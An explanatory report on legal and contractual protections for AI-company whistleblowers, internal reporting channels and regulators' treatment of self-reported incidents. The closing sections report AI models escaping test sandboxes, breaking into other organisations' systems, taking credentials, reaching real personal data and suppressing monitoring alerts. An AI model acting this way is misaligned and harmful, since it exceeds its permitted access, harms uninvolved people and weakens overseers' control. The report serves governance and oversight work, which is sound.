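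Vox published Piper's first article on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said he had not known about the provision, and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper's follow-up on 22 May, which North County Cruisers reproduces, describes company documents that cast doubt on his account. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. The company had given at least two people seven days to sign their exit documents. When one former employee refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI told him it would exclude him from future tender offers. These are occasional opportunities for staff of a private company to sell their shares, so he would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it.

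On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the terms were mutual, so anyone who had negotiated a promise that OpenAI would not criticise them remained bound.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

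1. The company will not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns about risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

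The fourth principle is the most contentious because it covers confidential information. The letter places two limits on it: staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures, and they should first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

In July the press reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask how many employees had requested such consent since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it.

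### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower. But employees may not know this, according to specialists interviewed for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Others may keep quiet because they would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

Even an employee with good legal advice may decide to stay silent. Suppose she has $2 million in equity, and her lawyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would let the company cancel it. Her expected loss from speaking out is $200,000 before legal fees, with no financial gain to offset it. The company pays almost nothing to include the clause.

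Laws against retaliation help only people who have already reported, so they don't stop contract clauses from deterring reports. The proposed federal AI bill would stop companies from using a contract to waive its protections, but Gitau and colleagues want it to ban the deterrent clauses themselves, with a provision modeled on SEC Rule 21F-17.

### How the SEC punishes the clause itself

*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, the SEC rule published in eCFR, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to identify a whistleblower whom the agreement silenced.

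In September 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million for breaking the rule. According to SEC (2023), new employees had to promise not to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. To receive deferred pay, which was sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to state that they had not complained to any government agency.

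D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff in 2017 to say they were free to talk to regulators, but it did not correct its employment contracts until 2019 or its exit releases until 2023. The SEC fined it despite the email. An AI company that finds a bad clause should amend the contract as well as reassure its staff.

Most fines have been much smaller. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* notes that the previous record fine for breaking this rule alone was $400,000. The security company Brink's paid that amount over contracts with at least 10,000 employees, or no more than $40 per employee. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 because its severance agreements made people give up whistleblower awards. Foot Locker had removed the clause before the SEC contacted it, according to the law firm Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued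 Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

That was the first such case under Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in April 2025, according to the firm's blog, Regulatory Oversight. The SEC had therefore not publicly charged OpenAI under the rule in Atkins's first year. Its reasons are not public. OpenAI had already changed its contracts, but the SEC charged Foot Locker even though it had done the same.

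The rule can apply to private AI companies. The law firm Seward & Kissel describes a 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a private company. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities violations. Like Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, it therefore helps someone reporting a dangerous model only if the company has misled investors. *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority in Adopting Rule* (2024), in National Law Review, also questions whether the SEC had the power to adopt it.

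California law fills part of the gap. When SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI warned that its ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting might not cover an agreement with an individual employee. The final version also names contracts, but it protects only covered safety staff who make the reports it allows.

### Unvested equity, arbitration and visas

A company that removes every gag clause can still pressure a reporter in other ways, the largest of which may be unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. An employee who is dismissed normally loses whatever has not vested.

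It is unclear whether a court would make the company replace lost equity. The federal bill would award double back pay but does not mention equity, and judges have often treated the value of lost shares as speculative. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity.

Arbitration clauses make employees take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is usually confidential, so other employees and the public may never learn of the danger that started the dispute. Sarbanes-Oxley bans such clauses for whistleblower claims brought under it. California tried to stop employers from requiring arbitration as a condition of employment, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that federal arbitration law overrode the state's ban. A broader ban therefore has to come from Congress, though companies can also give up the clauses voluntarily.

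Many AI researchers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. Someone on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A lawsuit will not be over by then. Gitau and colleagues propose that a reporter who makes a credible claim of retaliation receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

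A company can reduce all these pressures in its own contracts. It could promise that a reporter it wants to dismiss will first go on paid leave, with shares still vesting, until someone independent has reviewed the reasons. This would cost the company a few months' pay and equity and delay any threat to the employee's visa. The company could still cut off access to its systems immediately if it suspected a leak.

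### What an employer may keep secret

Companies also have good reasons for confidentiality. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights fit this description. A thief who copies them gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Publishing details of an unfixed security flaw is similarly dangerous, even when it is meant as a warning.

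In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, defines trade secrets as information that would help someone else replicate a system and take away the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is a wider category that includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no such advantage. A contract that treats both alike gives a memo about a skipped safety test the same protection as the model's weights.

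The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover trade secrets. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case.

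The immunity has several gaps for AI staff. It does not cover:

- a danger that breaks no law
- a disclosure to a journalist
- probably a report to the EU's AI Office, which is not a federal, state or local body
- a claim for breach of contract, because the immunity applies only to trade-secret law
- unlawful access to the information in the first place.

Employees also have to prove that they qualify for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. He said he wanted to report wrongdoing, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. A reporter who eventually wins on immunity may therefore still have to pay to fight the lawsuit.

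### How courts judge the documents a reporter takes

Documents make a report much stronger, but taking them can give the employer a reason to sue. American courts generally consider whether the reporter had proper access to the documents, how many they took, how relevant the documents were, and who received them.

Mary Cafasso, who worked for a defence contractor, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files while preparing a fraud case. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in protecting whistleblowers who take documents, but ruled against her because of her "vast and indiscriminate appropriation". To be protected, she would have had to explain why she reasonably needed the files.

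Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank, copied documents and reported his concerns to regulators, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a judge let him argue that public policy protected him, provided he had acted reasonably in taking the documents. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

The security analyst who found that contractors could copy the model's weights could probably justify keeping a few pages of access logs. He could not justify copying the security team's entire shared drive, and taking the weights to prove it was possible would be much worse. He cannot know in advance exactly what a judge would allow, so his contract should specify what he may keep.

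### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had accused him of leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his own account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for sending it. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that OpenAI objected to a line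 about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public.

OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The document is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive it was.

His two disclosures should be treated separately. A company should want employees to tell directors about weak security, because a board cannot fix problems that managers keep from it, and a contract should never make doing so a disciplinary matter. A company may reasonably require approval before an employee sends an internal document to outsiders, even trustworthy ones. But if the memo to directors also contributed to his dismissal, the company should have to show that it would have dismissed him for sharing the document even without the memo.

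Tomek Korbak's account of being dismissed over how he communicated with METR raises a similar question. A company that appoints an outside auditor should tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with that auditor, so that they can tell when cooperation becomes a leak.

### Outside researchers and safe harbours

People who test a company's AI models from outside usually have no employment contract with it, but they have accepted its terms of service. Those terms often forbid bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, which a safety tester may have to do. The company can then close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

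In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows their disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers from losing their accounts. Because companies cannot easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal. They also argued that companies' own access programmes are no substitute, because the company chooses who takes part.

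In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrowed more from software security. It called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

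Companies have adopted part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have disclosure policies that promise not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers who follow the rules. These policies come from conventional computer security, where a typical finding is a way into someone else's account. They fit less well when the finding is that a model gives dangerous advice or discriminates. Researchers looking for such problems should check before starting that the policy covers that kind of research.

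Even a generous safe harbour, like an employer's amnesty for error, does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The company that offers it also usually decides what counts as good faith. An evaluator who tests unreleased models may be required by contract to get the developer's approval before she publishes anything. A safe harbour does little for her, so her protection has to be in that contract.

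### A sound clause and three disclosures

A confidentiality clause that protects both the company and its reporters would do the following:

- List the real secrets, such as weights, source code, training methods, unrepaired security flaws and personal data, and put lighter limits on other internal information.
- State that anyone may report a suspected violation or a serious danger to the board, or to a public authority that oversees AI and keeps reports confidential, without notice or permission.
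- Quote the trade-secret immunity, and promise not to sue for breach of contract over a report that the clause allows.
- Let reporters copy documents they can properly access and reasonably need for the report, but never the weights.
- Leave people free to criticise the company using opinions and public facts.
- Bar the company from cancelling equity, blocking its sale or refusing an award because of a permitted report.
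- Allow public disclosure of a serious danger if the authority has not acted within a fixed period, or if waiting would risk irreversible harm. Trade secrets and technical details that would help an attacker stay protected.
- Cover contractors, outside evaluators and former staff, and override any older agreement that is stricter.

The table applies this clause to the security analyst's discovery, and compares it with a broad agreement that has no exceptions.

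| Who he tells | Broad agreement | Sound clause |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | A breach on paper, though a court may refuse to enforce it | Allowed, with the relevant access logs |
| A journalist | A breach | Allowed only if the regulator fails to act in time or the danger is urgent, and without technical details |
| A competitor | A breach, and possibly a crime | A breach, and possibly a crime |

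Reporting to the regulator is the easiest case. The analyst does not have to decide whether the weights' exposure is illegal, because the company has also agreed to allow reports of danger. The company risks little, since the regulator must keep the information confidential.

Disclosure to a journalist is a harder case. The conditions for it resemble the European Union's rules on going public, and would also let the analyst reveal the lapse but not how to exploit it. In the United States, they would bind the company only because it had agreed to them. If the clause gives the regulator 90 days to act, a company may fear that a newspaper story after that would still invite thieves, but it will have had three months to remove the contractors' access.

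The competitor has no claim to the information, whatever the analyst's motives. If he sends the competitor the weights or the access details, the company should be able to dismiss and sue him, even if he has also reported the problem to a regulator. An exception may be needed when the victim is another AI company, as Hugging Face was, because its security staff would need a warning within hours. The clause should let an employee warn the victim directly if the company does not do so at once, and should limit the warning to what the victim needs to protect itself.

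## Building the internal reporting channel at an AI company

A contract that lets employees report a danger is of little use if nobody at the company is ready to deal with the report. Most people report to their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in SEC-documented retaliation cases. The 95% figure doesn't show how risky internal reporting is, because it covers only people who suffered retaliation, and a company can only retaliate against a reporter it knows about.

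SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel. Illinois's SB 315 does the same, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Each company still decides most of the channel's design.

### Receiving the report

The company first has to decide whether to take reports anonymously or confidentially. Anonymous reporters are harder to question, but a two-way inbox solves much of this problem. OpenAI (2026) says in its Raising Concerns Policy that staff can question an anonymous reporter through its Integrity Line, and that the company cannot see metadata that would identify the reporter.

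A company can more easily give immunity to reporters whose names it knows, but it could extend immunity to anonymous reporters by issuing dated receipts. If the company later traced an error to someone who had reported it, that person could show the receipt to prove they had filed a report, as pilots do with the stamped strip they get from NASA.

The company must also decide whether reports go to someone on its staff or to an outsider. An in-house recipient understands the systems and can act within minutes, while an outsider has less reason to protect managers. A company that hires an outside hotline may still receive the reports itself. Anthropic collects anonymous reports through NAVEX, but when AIWI examined Anthropic's policy in December 2025, the reports went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying its safety framework.

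A company could have an outside service take reports that accuse a colleague or admit an error, and an in-house emergency line take reports of ongoing dangers. Anthropic already separates its channels by purpose, with an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its safety framework.

The reporting form should work on personal devices and be open to people who have left the company. It should ask whether the danger is continuing, which determines how fast the company must act. It should also ask whether the reporter took part in what they describe, which determines whether they need immunity.

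### Acknowledgement, conflicts of interest and triage

The company can send an automatic receipt at once, but a person should also confirm that they have read the report. OpenAI aims to do this within two business days, while the European Union directive allows seven days. The recorded date matters if the reporter later has to prove that the report came before a dismissal or within an immunity deadline.

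Before anyone investigates, the company has to keep the report away from people with a stake in the outcome: anyone named in the report, the reporter's managers, and anyone whose launch or bonus depends on the result. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report of misconduct to a team.

Lawyers who handle reports can also have a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company against the reporter. OpenAI's 2026 policy gives its Compliance team the central role instead. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the change but says it is unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and senior executives.

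Anthropic's choice of recipient has a similar weakness, because the Responsible Scaling Officer receives complaints about a framework he is responsible for applying. A report about the officer himself would go to Anthropic's president. A company should name substitutes like this in advance and send reports about its most senior executives straight to a board committee.

When triaging reports, the company should first check whether someone has to contain a danger immediately. Reports in earlier systems could mostly wait for an investigator, but an AI agent with an open connection can do damage in minutes. Containment should not wait for the conflict check, since an on-call engineer can close a connection without knowing who reported it. The company can then rank the remaining reports by severity and by how easy they are to check.

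Whoever triages reports must also ask whether anyone outside the company needs to know. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The instruction was a response to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). If a report waits a week for triage, the company could be late in telling the government.

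### Investigating outside the chain of command

Someone outside the reporter's chain of command should investigate, and should be able to start without a manager's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators can do this, even when a report concerns senior management, and that they can hire outside experts without permission. Anthropic also said the team that handles its reports includes AI experts, while OpenAI and Meta said their teams can consult AI experts elsewhere in the company.

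Managers can still regain control of an investigation when its outcome is decided. Under OpenAI's policy, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". If that manager is responsible for the project under investigation, the process loses much of its independence. A panel from other parts of the company should decide instead.

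OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently from misconduct. Compliance asks experts whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information, rather than opening a formal investigation. It can also pass the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee.

OpenAI has a good reason to review some safety concerns rather than investigate them. Many are disagreements about how much testing is enough, and a compliance officer is in no position to overrule the researchers. But other concerns involve facts that an investigator could establish. For example, an analyst who found that contractors could copy a model's weights could report this as a breach of security policy, which OpenAI would investigate, or as a weak safeguard, which it would only review. It would be better to investigate any disputed fact, however the report is labelled,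 and leave only the judgement about acceptable risk to the usual decision-makers.

### Feedback, the board and later checks

People who report a concern and hear nothing back tend to assume that no one acted on it. OpenAI promises an update on misconduct reports within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person who reported them when the review has ended. AIWI points out that the policy does not promise the monthly updates SB 53 requires, though the company may send them anyway.

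The company can tell the reporter what it found and what it changed without revealing how it disciplined a colleague. If it decides to do nothing, it should explain why, and the reporter should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Google received any credit for offering one.

Staff who report concerns also need a route to the board that managers cannot block. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee. Its published policy allows Compliance to escalate a concern to the board, but doesn't list the board as a contact or explain how staff can reach it. An inbox that only the board committee and its own adviser can read would give staff a direct route.

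The last step is to check whether anyone has retaliated. OpenAI may contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but only for "certain types of concerns", such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. Retaliation can come much later, in an annual review or a smaller equity grant. The Index scores companies on whether they monitor for retaliation for at least 12 months, and all nine scored zero.

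A check for retaliation should compare the reporter's pay, performance rating, duties and access with what they were before the report and with those of colleagues, rather than only ask the reporter. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so someone independent has to determine whether a poor review was honest. If the reporter is anonymous, the company can only ask through the reporting inbox.

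### What the companies promise

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so at the time. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published part of its policy that December and has since updated it. The table shows the two published policies and what the other companies had disclosed by June 2026, when the Index stopped collecting evidence.

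| Company | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or anonymous line | No retaliation, a reply in two business days, an update in 30 days |
| Anthropic | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Breaches of its safety framework, with other matters under an unpublished policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, including through an anonymous line | No retaliation, confidentiality |
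| Google DeepMind | Employees and extended workforce | Breaches of Google's code of conduct | Channels named in the code | No retaliation |
| Meta | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Lawbreaking, safety concerns, misleading statements about AI | Integrity line, with a separate AI procedure in development | No retaliation, confidentiality |
| xAI | Employees | Includes imminent threats to public safety | Includes government agencies | No retaliation, confidentiality |

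Google, Meta and xAI have not published their full policies, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' answers to surveys. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it keeps its policy private because the policy applies only to xAI employees. Most such policies apply only to a company's own employees, and that does not justify hiding them from people deciding whether to work there.

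Of the remaining companies in the Index, Alibaba Cloud tells staff to report breaches of its code of ethics to a compliance officer. Mistral says it has a policy and an anonymous channel but has published no details. The Index found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The Index also scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 measures. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, and no other company exceeds 0.5. These scores are only a rough guide to quality. A company gets zero wherever the Index finds no information, and Google's unpublished policy outscores OpenAI's published one partly because of Google's own answers. OpenAI received a zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although its policy describes it.

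AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI made on the previous version. It also warns that internal policies usually give employees no rights they can enforce in court.

A company's conduct can fall short of its policy. Meta gets full marks for prohibiting retaliation, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute reports that an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and that she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

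None of these companies has published a promise of immunity for people who report their own errors, and the Index has no measure for such a promise. Its "honest mistakes" measure covers only people whose reports turn out to be wrong.

OpenAI promises not to punish employees for reporting their own mistakes, but it does not promise to overlook the mistakes themselves. Its definitions make this omission worse. OpenAI counts a breach of its AI policies as misconduct only if the breach was intentional, but the definition has no such limit for its other policies, including those on security. An engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet would therefore want to know which kind of policy she had broken.

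### Blameless postmortems

Software companies already have a method for discussing errors without punishing people. After an outage, the engineers involved hold a blameless postmortem. They build a timeline from logs and messages, and each person explains what they saw and why their actions made sense at the time. The group then lists the conditions that contributed to the failure, assigns each repair an owner and a deadline, and circulates the written account so other teams can learn from it. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, advises assuming that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

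This assumption makes people more willing to give details, and it directs attention to things the company can change. In the Kalmar case, investigators conducting a postmortem would have asked why the hospital kept two strengths of the same drug side by side. Engineers already know the method, so an AI company can extend it to near misses without persuading them that it works. But the company needs a reporting channel to start the process, since a near miss, unlike an outage, may be visible only to the person responsible.

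Blameless incident review fails when someone acted deliberately, because it assumes good intentions. If an engineer disabled a safety check and edited the log to show that it had run, a group that trusted the log would reach the wrong conclusion. If someone questioned the log, an open discussion would show the engineer what others suspected and give her time to destroy evidence. A team used to avoiding blame might also record the falsification as a gap in the process. And few people will write in a widely shared document that a director told them to hide a result.

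A company therefore needs a rule for when to refer part of a postmortem to investigators. If the group finds signs of falsified records, concealment or pressure from a manager, whoever leads the postmortem should preserve the logs and hand over that part of the case. The rest of the postmortem can continue. The investigators should rely on other evidence, not on what people volunteered in the postmortem, or engineers will start to treat every postmortem as an interrogation. The panel that applies the company's culpability test can decide what happens next.

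### Independent advice for insiders

Someone who sees a worrying result may not know whether it is serious enough to report, and asking a colleague can reveal the concern. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for this situation. An insider asks a question anonymously through a secure platform, and AIWI and the insider together choose independent experts to answer it. The insider is supposed to phrase the question without revealing confidential information.

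That condition protects the insider from a claim for breach of contract, but it means an expert can say only whether a kind of model behaviour would be alarming in general, not whether the company's own test results are. Whistleblower laws may also not protect the consultation, because it isn't a report to anyone with the power to act.

Employees can disclose more to a lawyer, because federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to lawyers about suspected violations of law. AIWI advises people with high-stakes concerns to consult a lawyer before reporting internally, and helps them find free legal help. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

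This advice makes sense for someone who suspects the company's leaders of wrongdoing, but it would be excessive for an engineer who has misconfigured a test machine. Delay could also be dangerous if the machine is still online. A company can make the choice easier by paying for a few hours of advice from a lawyer the employee chooses, and by stating in its contracts that staff may use services like Third Opinion.

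### The safety teams due by 31 December 2026

Under a White House accord signed in September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. Each company is also to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these commitments, which the White House published in December.

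None of these commitments requires a company to protect people who report problems, whether they report to the new team or belong to it. They are also voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving the accord legal force.

Existing law may give the new teams some protection. At a frontier developer in California, people who monitor model safety will probably count as covered employees under SB 53, but other staff who bring problems to the team may not. The companies could protect both groups by writing the reporting procedure into the standards due in January and by giving reporters an address for contacting the new board committee directly.

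### One near miss from report to final check

Suppose an AI company has adopted the procedure described above, along with a written promise of immunity for inadvertent errors reported within ten days. On the evening of Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer sets up a sealed environment for testing a new model. The next morning she finds that the environment has been connected to the internet all night.

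- **Tuesday 2 March, 8.40 am.** She closes the connection and saves the logs. At 9.15 she files a confidential report with the outside service, stating that the error was hers. The service sends her a dated receipt.
- **Tuesday 2 March, 10 am.** The service gives the on-call security engineer the name of the environment but not hers. The logs show that the model made no outside connections. The security engineer pauses similar tests until someone has checked their settings.
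- **Wednesday 3 March.** Compliance acknowledges the report and checks for conflicts. Her team leader wrote the setup instructions, so he can't investigate. Compliance appoints two engineers from another department.
- **Friday 12 March.** The investigators have checked 80 test environments and found five more with open connections. The company's template leaves internet access on unless someone switches it off.
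- **Tuesday 16 March.** Her team and the investigators hold a blameless postmortem. They decide to make "off" the default and to add an alarm for any connection from a sealed environment. Each repair has an owner and is due by 31 March.
- **Thursday 1 April.** Compliance tells her what the investigators found, confirms that both repairs are in place and closes the case without disciplining her. The board committee receives a summary, without her name, at its April meeting.
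- **May 2027, October 2027 and April 2028.** Someone outside her department compares her pay, rating, duties and access with those from before the report. The last check follows her annual review.

Confidentiality gives her little protection here because the environment's records show who set it up, so her safety depends on the promise of immunity. The promise also benefits the company, which learned of five other open connections in return for not punishing one mistake.

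Suppose the investigation had also found that one of the other five environments had been online for three weeks and that someone had deleted the alerts. The investigators would take that environment out of the postmortem and secure its records before telling the team. The engineer would keep her immunity, but whoever deleted the alerts would have lost the chance to earn a lighter penalty by confessing before anyone suspected.

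If the logs had shown the model reaching another company's systems, the security engineer would have had to contain it and alert the board committee that morning. The developer would also have had to warn the other company and work out which authorities to tell, long before the investigators knew why the connection was open.

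## Deciding how regulators treat a company that reports its own incident

A company that discovers its own safety failure has to decide whether to report it, much like an engineer who has left a test environment online. Telling a regulator lets other developers look for the same fault, but it also supplies evidence for a fine or lawsuit against the company. Several AI developers faced this choice in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

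### What the companies disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it after escaping from a test of their hacking skills. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

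The news led Anthropic to check its tests too. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. It published its account on 30 July.

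Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it now concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic said its early analysis was limited partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. A regulator that wants fast reports has to accept that some of them will be wrong.

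### The investigations that followed

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

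California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about its testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a figure that came from OpenAI itself, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that the state also cites OpenAI's publications, including one reporting that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

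### Whether investigation discourages candour

A company watching these events might conclude that it should publish less. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help other developers prevent similar incidents, but they are also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Developers that kept quiet about similar incidents face no such lawsuit, and nobody knows how many there are.

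But the people harmed have a strong claim to an investigation. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees did not agree to take part in a test, and they can't rely on a blog post by the company responsible to learn what happened to their data. California also says that OpenAI answered a subpoena in September mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If that is right, the state would have learned little more than OpenAI wanted to publish if it had relied on voluntary candour.

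The OpenAI case is also a poor example of a company suffering for its honesty. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Anthropic has a better claim to credit because two of its victims were unaware until Anthropic told them, although it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Research on American environmental law suggests that investigation can increase disclosure. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. A regulator can combine enforcement with leniency by investigating every serious incident and reducing the penalty for a company that reported it promptly.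 The Commission could do this with Anthropic, because opening an investigation does not commit it to a fine.

### What the law requires companies to report

Developers do not have a free choice about every incident.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
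| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
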